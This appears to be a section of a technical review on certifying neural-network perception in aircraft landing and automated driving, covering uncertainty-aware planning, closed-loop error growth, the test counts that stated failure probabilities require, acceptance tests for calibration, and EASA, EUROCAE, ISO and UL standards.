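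The second test is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture. Under the model, the car had a guaranteed 99.91% probability of success from two starting states. In both, it was already well up the slope and moving quickly towards the goal.

The guarantees also depend heavily on how finely the engineer divides the space. In a comparison with the first system, tiles 1 unit wide gave a guaranteed success probability of 3.6%, and tiles half as wide gave 99.98%. The agent was the same, so a poor bound may only mean that the model is too coarse.

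Peper and colleagues take the median confidence across all the states, because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. A median of 78% means that about half of the states have a lower confidence. If one of those is the last 100 m before the runway, the median is a poor measure of confidence in the landing. Using the worst state's confidence would be safer, but it may be close to zero merely because the aircraft seldom visits that state.

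The number of states is the main obstacle to using either method for a real landing. With 30 bins for each of the six numbers in an aircraft's pose, there are 729 million states, and 100 images per state would require about 73 billion images. Peper and colleagues suggest adaptive tiles and models that share data between neighbouring states. Engineers could also leave out pose numbers that hardly affect the errors, but they would have to justify this.

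### Planning around prediction sets

A planner can also use uncertainty directly, by keeping the car away from every place where another road user might be. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues proposed doing this with conformal prediction in 2023. Engineers compare a network's forecasts of pedestrians' paths with recorded paths, and use the errors to set the radius of a circle around each forecast position at each future moment. The planner then computes a path that stays outside all the circles, with a margin for the car's size.

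Suppose the car plans ten steps ahead, and the engineers want the pedestrian to stay inside all ten circles 95% of the time. By the addition rule, each circle needs 99.5% coverage, which requires at least 199 recorded paths. If the engineers instead give each recorded path a single score, such as its largest error relative to a fixed scale that grows with time, they don't have to divide the error rate among the circles, and 19 paths are enough. The radii would depend heavily on which 19 paths were recorded, though.

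The 95% applies to one plan. A car that makes ten new plans a second makes 600 in a minute, and adding up a 5% risk for each gives no guarantee. To cover a longer drive, the engineers have to divide the permitted risk among all the steps, which enlarges the circles.

Other planners use the predicted distribution to shape the forbidden area. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, draw an ellipse that contains the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability, then enlarge it by the size of both vehicles. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, a 95% ellipse extends 2.45 standard deviations along each principal axis. If the true standard deviations are 20% larger than predicted, the vehicle's centre is outside the 95% ellipse 12.5% of the time instead of 5%. Conformal calibration would correct this on average.

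### Fewer collisions or only more caution

McAllister and colleagues write that a vehicle designed only to avoid collisions would never move. Experiments on uncertainty-aware planning therefore need to measure progress as well as safety.

The largest reported improvement comes from *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026), which describes a pipeline that passes on the uncertainty in other vehicles' intentions, in their forecast paths and in the vehicle's own position. The pipeline had no collisions in 100 simulated trials, while a planner that ignored uncertainty collided in 36% of trials. A conventional planner with a limit on the collision probability collided in 10%, and 14.2% of the time it found no path that satisfied its constraints. The paper reports that all three kinds of uncertainty were necessary to avoid collisions.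 However, 100 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%, and collision counts alone do not show how much slower the vehicle drove.

*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) gives some evidence that a planner using predictive uncertainty can reduce collisions without merely driving more cautiously. On recorded scenes, its planner had a collision rate of 0.96%, compared with 3.71% and 6.87% for two earlier planners. Its average acceleration was about the same as theirs, and after five seconds its planned position was 1.2 m from the human driver's, compared with 3.0 m and 2.4 m for theirs. But the three systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from using uncertainty.

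Shah and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of one kind of uncertainty by comparing two nearly identical networks that forecast the movements of other road users. One of them, HAICU, also takes uncertainty about what an object is as input, for example 60% pedestrian and 40% cyclist. Both supplied forecasts to the same planner, which drove a simulated car among vehicles that reacted to it.

| Measure | HAICU, 3 s ahead | Other network, 3 s ahead | HAICU, 8 s ahead | Other network, 8 s ahead |
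|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Progress relative to an expert | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Time to collision, seconds | 1.44 | 0.89 | 2.52 | 1.19 |

With the short horizon, the car using HAICU kept a larger margin and made less progress, as expected from a more cautious planner. With the long horizon, it did better on both. The differences in time to collision are uncertain because the standard errors are between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds. Shah and colleagues report no collision rates.

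The simulated scenes in the driving test also contained no uncertainty about objects' classes, so HAICU could use its extra input only in training, on a different dataset. Its forecasts gave the true paths a higher likelihood than the other network's, but its calibration error was no lower. The experiment therefore supports HAICU's forecasts but does not directly test whether passing on class uncertainty makes driving safer.

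They also scaled HAICU's predicted covariances before passing them to the planner. Dividing by four raised progress from 0.60 to 0.70 and reduced the time to collision from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. Dividing by three gave the highest overall score, 0.77, but the difference from the unscaled score of 0.73 is within the margin of error. Multiplying by five lowered the score to 0.64. The original covariances were probably too large, and the planner had been giving other vehicles more room than it needed.

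Engineers can test whether an uncertainty estimate predicts collisions before they pass it to a planner. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this for UniAD, a driving system whose developers trained its parts together. It measures how often a plan that would lead to a collision receives a higher uncertainty than a harmless one. Guessing would achieve 50%. Monte Carlo dropout achieved 64%, a deep ensemble 82% and the best method in the paper 90%. A planner that relied on the dropout estimate would slow down in many harmless situations and miss many dangerous ones.

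### When the controller changes what the camera sees

Most tests of a single part use recorded data, in which the part's output has no influence on the next image. In operation, the controller acts on each output, and its actions determine the next image. A network that is well calibrated on the recordings may therefore be poorly calibrated once the controller acts on its output.

Suppose nearly all the test images come from approaches by human pilots who stayed within 5 m of the centreline. One large error by the network could make the controller steer the aircraft 12 m to the side. The network was trained on few images from there, so its next errors may be larger and its standard deviations less reliable.

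If the network fails on one image in a thousand and an approach consists of 600 images, it would fail on an average of 0.6 images per approach when tested on recordings. If each failure instead takes the aircraft to a place where the network keeps failing until the approach ends, the average is about 150. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved a similar result for networks that imitate a human driver: the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps.

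Tests on recordings hide this even when they include the planner. Shah and colleagues explain that such open-loop tests put the vehicle back in its recorded position after every step, so the effects of a bad decision cannot build up. The results above for *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* and UniAD come from open-loop tests.

Other road users also react to the vehicle. McAllister and colleagues criticise the usual sequence of predicting what others will do and then deciding how to act, because it assumes that the decision does not affect others' behaviour. Whether a motorway driver makes room may depend on whether the automated car has begun to pull in. A forecast for three to ten seconds ahead that ignores this may cover the entire road, leaving the planner no permitted path. McAllister and colleagues suggest predicting others' movements separately for each action the car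 could take. The conformal planner has the same problem, since its guarantee assumes that the car's actions do not affect how pedestrians move.

One reply is to measure errors separately for each state. If engineers know the error rates at 12 m from the centreline, how often human pilots fly there no longer matters. Peper and colleagues collected their data this way by placing the agent in every tile. The braking experiment by Cleaveland and colleagues supports the approach, because detection rates from drives at a constant 6 m/s gave correct bounds for a car that started at 20 m/s and controlled its own brakes. However, the state has to include everything that affects the errors. Hard braking tips a car's nose down and changes the camera's view, so on a real road the state might also have to include the tilt.

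Engineers can also collect the data while the system is in control. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed letting a trained network act, recording the correct action for each situation it gets into, retraining it on those examples, and repeating this several times. The same procedure can supply images for recalibration. It needs a simulator or a safety pilot who can take over. A new controller would lead to different situations and require new data, which also makes Klamann's plan to reuse approved modules more difficult.

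Feedback can reduce errors too, because a system that makes a new plan every fraction of a second can correct the last one. Shah and colleagues included a simple forecast in which every vehicle continues at its current speed, with the same small variance at every future moment. Its predicted distributions were extremely poor, with an average negative log-likelihood of 1,720 over eight seconds, compared with 3.29 for the network without class uncertainty. Yet the car that used this forecast had a driving score of 0.72, well above that network's 0.55. The researchers conclude that the quality of the predicted distribution matters more for planning than the accuracy of the predicted position. This result does not fit their conclusion well, though it may reflect the test scenes, in which many vehicles moved at nearly constant speed.

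A more demanding reply is to prove that the controller tolerates all errors up to a set size. Peper and colleagues describe earlier work on such "perception contracts". Suppose engineers can prove that the aircraft stays within 10 m of the centreline as long as every position estimate is less than 6 m wrong. They must then show that the network meets this limit everywhere within those 10 m, including places where pilots seldom fly. If the aircraft starts inside the region, each estimate within the limit keeps it there for the next image, so the controller can't take it anywhere the tests did not cover.

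The limit has to hold for every image, though. The addition rule guarantees a probability of violation below 0.1% over 600 images only if fewer than two images per million violate the limit. A controller that ignores isolated outliers could tolerate more violations, because only several bad estimates in a row could move the aircraft out of the region. To find out how often such runs occur, the engineers would have to measure how errors in successive images are correlated.

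## How much test data a stated probability needs, and what certifiers accept

A limit of fewer than two bad images per million is useful only if an engineer can show that the network meets it. A short calculation gives the smallest number of tests that could show this.

If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, statisticians reject every value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

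(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be 3% after 100 clean trials. Showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials, and one in a billion takes about three billion. The limit on bad images was one in 600,000, so showing that a system meets it takes 1.8 million images. Even if all 18 approaches that FAA staff observed in Florida had gone perfectly, the failure rate of Daedalean's system could have been as high as 15%.

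If one of the n trials fails, the bound rises from 3/n to 4.7/n, and with ten failures it is 17/n. A test that permits no failures also rejects many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.0004 has only a 30% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. With 17,000 trials and up to ten permitted failures, the same system would pass more than 90% of the time, and a pass would still show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001.

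The trials also have to be independent, which successive images from one approach are not. If the outcomes for any two of m images have a correlation of r, the images are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent ones. With 600 images per approach and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten per approach. The 1.8 million images would then be worth only 30,000.

### Learning more from each approach

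Counting failures ignores how large each error was. An engineer who records the errors can estimate their standard deviation, with a relative uncertainty of about 1/√(2n) for n Gaussian errors. With 200 approaches, that uncertainty is 5%, which is small enough to reveal the 20% understatement in the opening example. Detecting the same fault by counting runway excursions would take thousands of approaches.

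Converting a standard deviation to a probability of 0.0004 then requires assuming that the errors are Gaussian, which 200 approaches cannot confirm so far out in the tail. Errors that follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation fall inside the Gaussian 95% interval 94.7% of the time. An engineer who checked only that coverage would need tens of thousands of approaches to notice the difference. But under the Student-t distribution, the probability of an error beyond 3.33 standard deviations on one side is about 0.004, nine times the Gaussian figure.

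Conformal prediction makes no such assumption, so guaranteeing a miss rate of at most one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration cases. With exactly that many, the method uses the largest score in the set, so one badly labelled image could determine the width of every interval. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. When the largest of n scores sets the limit, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds α is (1 − α)^n, the same expression as in the rule of three. For a million cases and a rate of one in a million, that chance is 37%. Reducing it to 5% takes three million cases.

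### When two parts have to fail together

These numbers explain much of the appeal of functional decomposition. Imagine that a landing ends in an accident only if the network misplaces the runway and a separate monitor fails to notice. If each fails once in a thousand approaches, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Testing the whole system for that rate takes three million clean approaches. Testing the parts takes about 3,000 trials each, or 6,000 in total. (With 95% confidence in each part, the engineer has only about 90% confidence in both. About 3,700 trials each would restore the 95%.)

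Testing in parts reduces the number of trials only where one part backs up another. If the failure of any part causes an accident, the failure rates add up. Showing a failure rate of one in 1,000 for a chain of three parts then means showing a rate of one in 3,000 for each part, which takes 9,000 trials without a failure. The three parts together need 27,000 trials, while testing the complete chain needs 3,000. Testing in parts can still be cheaper, because running a network on a recorded image costs far less than flying an approach.

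In the case of the network and its monitor, the saving depends entirely on independence. The probability that both fail is

P(network fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the network has failed).

The monitor's 3,000 trials on ordinary images do not measure the second factor, the chance that the monitor misses a network failure. To show that this chance is below one in a thousand, the engineer needs 3,000 network failures, all caught by the monitor. If the network fails once per thousand approaches, collecting these cases takes three million approaches, as many as testing the whole system would have taken.

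She can collect failures faster by provoking them. Valentin and colleagues did this by shifting the far corners of the runway in all their validation images. If the monitor detects all 300 of 300 provoked failures, the second factor is below 1% and the joint rate is below one in 100,000. But the provoked failures have to resemble the real ones, because a monitor that detects every shifted corner may still miss a runway outline distorted by snow.

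The design can also provide evidence of independence, since the two parts may use different sensors and training data and come from different development teams. These differences make common failures less likely, but by an unknown amount. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on conventional software. They had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

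### The classic limits

For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion hours without such a failure to show this with 95% confidence. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to fly that many hours.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined ways to avoid this much testing and rejected all of them. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling number of failures as programmers correct a program, still needed far too much testing. Combining several versions of a program would help only if the versions failed independently, and no feasible experiment could establish that at such low failure rates.

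In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Take an assessor who begins by considering all failure rates equally plausible. If the software then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s).

A record of 1,000 hours without failure therefore gives only an even chance of another 1,000. For 99.9% confidence in the next 10,000 hours, the assessor needs about ten million hours of failure-free operation. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a good development process or experience with similar programs, and found it too weak to support the most extreme claims.

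Aviation authorities avoid the problem for conventional software by not asking for its failure rate. They assign a development assurance level based on the consequences of a failure, and higher levels require a more rigorous development process. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, the European body that develops industry standards for aviation equipment, gives an example. A function whose failure would be catastrophic needs level A, the highest, on a large passenger aircraft, but may need only level C on many small general aviation aircraft.

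The process works because engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement, which they cannot do with a network. The National Academies conclude that verification of learned components has to rely on testing. Butler and Finelli found this kind of evidence inadequate for the highest levels of reliability.

### Starting from a cautious prior

Prior knowledge of a system could reduce the number of trials needed, but an ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior distribution over failure rates, which few assessors could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues developed in 2011, requires the assessor to state only one belief, for example that the failure rate is at most ε with probability θ. The method then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief.

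To see how it works, let the claim be that the failure rate is at most b, where b is larger than ε. In the worst case, the good systems all fail at exactly the rate ε, and the others fail at a rate just above b, where a clean record is least likely to expose them. After n clean trials, the confidence in the claim is then

θ(1 − ε)^n / [ θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n ].

An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the rate is at most one in 10,000 needs about 830 clean trials to become 95% confident that it is at most one in 1,000. This is a little over a quarter of what the rule of three requires. If she is only 50% confident beforehand, she needs about 3,300, slightly more than the rule of three requires.

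The reduction doesn't make the hardest claims testable. Scaled to one failure in a billion hours, the first example still requires 830 million hours of testing. The assessor also has to justify her prior. For a landing network, she might use records from shadow mode, but these support the prior only if the network has not changed since they were made. In 2019, Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied the method to road tests of automated cars.

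A stronger result is available for a part so simple that it may contain no faults at all. Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 that two parts fail together with a probability of at most

P(first part fails) × P(second part has any fault).

Whether the monitor contains a fault is settled before the flight and doesn't depend on the image, so the probability of a fault can be multiplied by the network's failure rate even if the two parts' failures are correlated. If the network fails once in a thousand approaches and an assessor puts the chance of any fault in the monitor at one in a thousand, the chance that both fail on the same approach is at most one in a million.

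This is a good argument for a simple monitor, but not for a second network. The National Academies expect perception systems built with machine learning never to be perfect. "No fault" must also mean that the monitor never lets a dangerous error pass, not just that its code is correct. The landing system's integrity test could run flawlessly and still accept the runway outline shifted by snow.

### From a requirement to an acceptance test

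An uncertainty estimate needs its own acceptance test, and someone must first decide what to require of it. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) propose five steps in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*. Developers collect the requirements, express them as numbers, choose a method, test its estimates, and search for systematic weaknesses.

One of their examples is a factory where a network inspects products and sends doubtful ones to a person. Fewer than one in 10,000 products may leave the factory with a defect. To show this by the rule of three, the factory would have to recheck 30,000 products that passed inspection and find no defect. A requirement such as "contribute to defensive driving" cannot be tested until someone states it as a number.

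Sicking and colleagues also explain why the usual method of testing small units doesn't work inside a network. Engineers know what a car's battery and tyres do, but a network has no such meaningful units. Engineers can also add a spare part to a car in case one fails, whereas adding a layer to a network doesn't make it safer. A network's inputs may also have a million dimensions, so even a large test set covers them sparsely. Sicking and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating tests of uncertainty estimates on dangerous situations and on the transition to unfamiliar data.

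Valentin gives a complete acceptance test with numerical limits. Its first check is marginal calibration. For every probability p, engineers take the central interval to which the network assigns probability p and measure how often it contains the true value. This share must be at least 0.9 × p, so a 90% interval passes if it contains the true value at least 81% of the time.

The second check measures dispersion, or how spread out the predictions are compared with the real outcomes. As in quantile recalibration, engineers compute for each image the share u of the predicted distribution that lies below the true value. For a calibrated network, u has a variance of 1/12. If the predicted distributions are too narrow, many true values lie in the tails, so u is often close to 0 or 1 and its variance increases. Valentin accepts a variance up to 10% above 1/12.

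For Gaussian errors whose true standard deviation is a times the stated one, the variance of u is

arcsin( a² / (1 + a²) ) / (2π).

With a = 1 this equals 1/12, or 0.083. With a = 1.2, as in the opening example, it is 0.100, which is 21% too high. Given enough images, the dispersion check would reject that network.

The third step repeats both checks within subgroups, such as different times of day. Every group needs enough images, because even a perfectly calibrated network can fail the checks by chance when a group is small.

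### How many images per subgroup

Valentin simulated a perfect network to find out how many images are enough. He drew true values from a standard Gaussian distribution, used the same distribution as the network's prediction, and ran the calibration check 100 times for each sample size. The table shows how often the network failed the check.

| Tolerance | 10 samples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
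|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 82% | 55% | 13% | 0% |
| 10% | 88% | 64% | 31% | 2% | 0% |
| 20% | 80% | 44% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

He recommends about 10,000 images per subgroup with a tolerance of 10%, so testing every combination of five times of day and four runway surfaces would take about 200,000 images. Valentin and colleagues later had 1,261 validation images for their landing system. With 1,000 images, a perfect network would fail the check almost one time in three.

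The narrowest intervals seem to cause most of these failures. With 1,000 images, the interval with a stated probability of 5% should contain about 50 true values, but the count falls below the limit of 45 by chance about one time in five. With 10,000 images, the expected count is 500, and it falls below 450 only about 1% of the time. Much of the data is therefore needed to check intervals close to the network's estimate, although the landing decision depends on the tails.

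Valentin gives the false rejection rate at 10,000 samples as about 1% in his text but 2% in his table. His simulation used only 100 runs, which is too few to distinguish the two. By the rule of three, even a zero in the table shows only that the rate is below 3%.

The difference affects the final decision, which depends on how many checks fail. Valentin assumes that a good network fails each check with a probability of 1%, and rejects a network if its number of failures would have a probability below 0.1% under the resulting binomial distribution. With 20 subgroups and two checks for each, three failures out of 40 have a probability of 0.7% and are acceptable, while four have a probability of 0.06% and are not. If a good network really fails each check 2% of the time, the same rule would accept five failures. The formula also treats the checks as independent, although both checks for a subgroup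 use the same images.

### Faults that the acceptance test would miss

A network that is badly overconfident only at dusk could fail both checks for the dusk subgroup, pass the other 38, and still be accepted, because the rule allows two failures out of 40. Valentin introduced the subgroups to catch this kind of fault. Engineers could repeat any failed check on new images from the same subgroup, since a chance failure would probably not recur.

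The 10% tolerance also causes a problem in the tails because it applies to the share of hits. An interval with a stated probability of 99.9% passes if it contains the truth 89.9% of the time. With 10,000 images, this permits about 1,000 misses where a calibrated network would have ten.

The other levels and the dispersion check would reveal such a large error if the distribution had the right shape. But a network with Gaussian errors and stated standard deviations that should be 9% larger would pass both checks. In the opening example, the network stated a standard deviation of 4.5 m, and the true one would be 4.9 m. The probability of being beyond the runway's edge would then be 0.0011 instead of 0.0004, so the aircraft should go around instead of landing.

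A limit on misses would use the data better. At the 99.9% level, 10,000 independent images should produce about ten misses if the network is calibrated and about 61 if it understates the standard deviation as in the opening example. Engineers could easily tell the two cases apart. But for a threshold of one in a million, 10,000 images would usually produce no misses, and the test would again depend on the assumed shape of the tail.

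### What aviation authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, is still writing its rules for machine learning. In November 2025 it published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA intends to extend the framework to more areas of aviation later, and a second proposal will apply it to individual fields. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet answered the comments.

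EASA's concept papers already give manufacturers guidance, and they classify systems by the role left to people. A camera system that shows the pilot a position would be level 1 (assistance), and one that lands the aircraft under a pilot's supervision would be level 2. Level 3 covers advanced automation with little or no human intervention. In June EASA (2026) released a draft extending the guidance to level 3 and accepted comments until 12 August.

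The concept papers are not regulations, but EASA already applies the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are additional requirements for features that existing rules don't cover. The UK CAA's *Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* also refers to the first version of EASA's guidance.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) summarised the evidence it looks for. Applicants should show that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions. They also have to show that their data are representative, that the network generalises to new data and copes with disturbances, and that validation covers abnormal and extreme cases as well as normal ones. After approval, somebody has to monitor the system for declining performance and changes in the data. The amount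 of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system.

The summary mentions neither uncertainty estimates nor a minimum number of tests. A calibrated standard deviation would fit its request for information about a system's limitations, but an applicant could apparently meet that request in other ways. The safety assessment chapter of *CoDANN II*, a report by EASA and Daedalean on the design assurance of neural networks, does have a section on estimating and validating uncertainty. It also covers unfamiliar inputs and the integration of a network with a conventional filter. A later research project examined data representativeness, robustness and what EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls a "generalisation guarantee", and the agency planned to use the findings in its rulemaking.

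On testing in parts, EASA says that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system to its components, as they do in conventional development. EASA also says that an AI tool may not need qualification if an aviation organisation fully and independently verifies everything the tool produces. Otherwise, the organisation has to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This applies to tools that organisations use in their work, not to on-board equipment. A runway monitor would also fall short of full verification, since it can miss some errors.

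### A standard that keeps moving

Regulations usually leave technical details to industry standards. EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based engineering association, have had a joint committee on machine learning since 2019. Its main standard, ARP6983/ED-324, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE wants authorities to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, a method applicants can use to show that they meet the rules.

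The committee released a mature draft for comments in the summer of 2025, and EASA's proposal refers to it. The target publication date has moved several times. An older version of EUROCAE's committee page gave December 2025. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026, and the annual report then gave the third quarter of 2026. A later version of EUROCAE's page still lists the standard as a draft, due by the end of December.

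The standard has no requirements, for uncertainty estimates or anything else, until the committee publishes it. Its general approach is closer to development assurance than to counting failures, because it extends the rules for a careful process to data collection and model training. The committee has separate groups for the learning process, for implementation and verification, and for system-level safety, which suggests that applicants will have to present evidence for both the learned part and the system that contains it.

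### Standards for cars and other machines

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It adapts the approach of ISO 26262 to learned components. Developers derive the AI system's safety requirements from the vehicle's, assign them to the system's components, and collect evidence at each level. The document therefore supports testing in parts, but developers must still validate the vehicle. It treats uncertainty estimation as one possible safety measure, and developers have to justify the measures they choose.

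ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers functional safety and AI across industries. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. It discusses uncertainty as one of the properties that affect an AI system's risk. It also describes designs in which a conventional component supervises a learned one and keeps its output within safe limits. Engineers can then test the learned component's role separately, provided they can specify the limits. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, with a part for requirements.

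In 2024 the German standards institute published DIN SPEC 92005, which deals only with uncertainty quantification in machine learning. It provides common terms and guidance for developing and using uncertainty estimates. It is voluntary and does not have the status of a full German standard. Because it covers only the uncertainty estimates of a learned component, a developer who follows it still needs a separate argument that the aircraft or car is safe.

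UL 4600 addresses the problem at the level of the whole product. The National Academies describe it as a good example of how to develop safety cases, which document design decisions, risk assessments, tests and measures against hazards. It does not prescribe a method for quantifying uncertainty or a fixed number of tests. A developer can argue for the safety of each part separately, as long as the safety case also covers how the parts interact and the assumptions about other parts that each one depends on.

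Under UL 4600, a developer who wants credit for a landing network's standard deviations must state that they are calibrated, name the conditions where this holds, and attach the evidence. Valentin's checks could be part of that evidence. An assessor could then ask how many separate approaches the 10,000 images came from, and what supports the shape of the error distribution beyond the largest recorded error.
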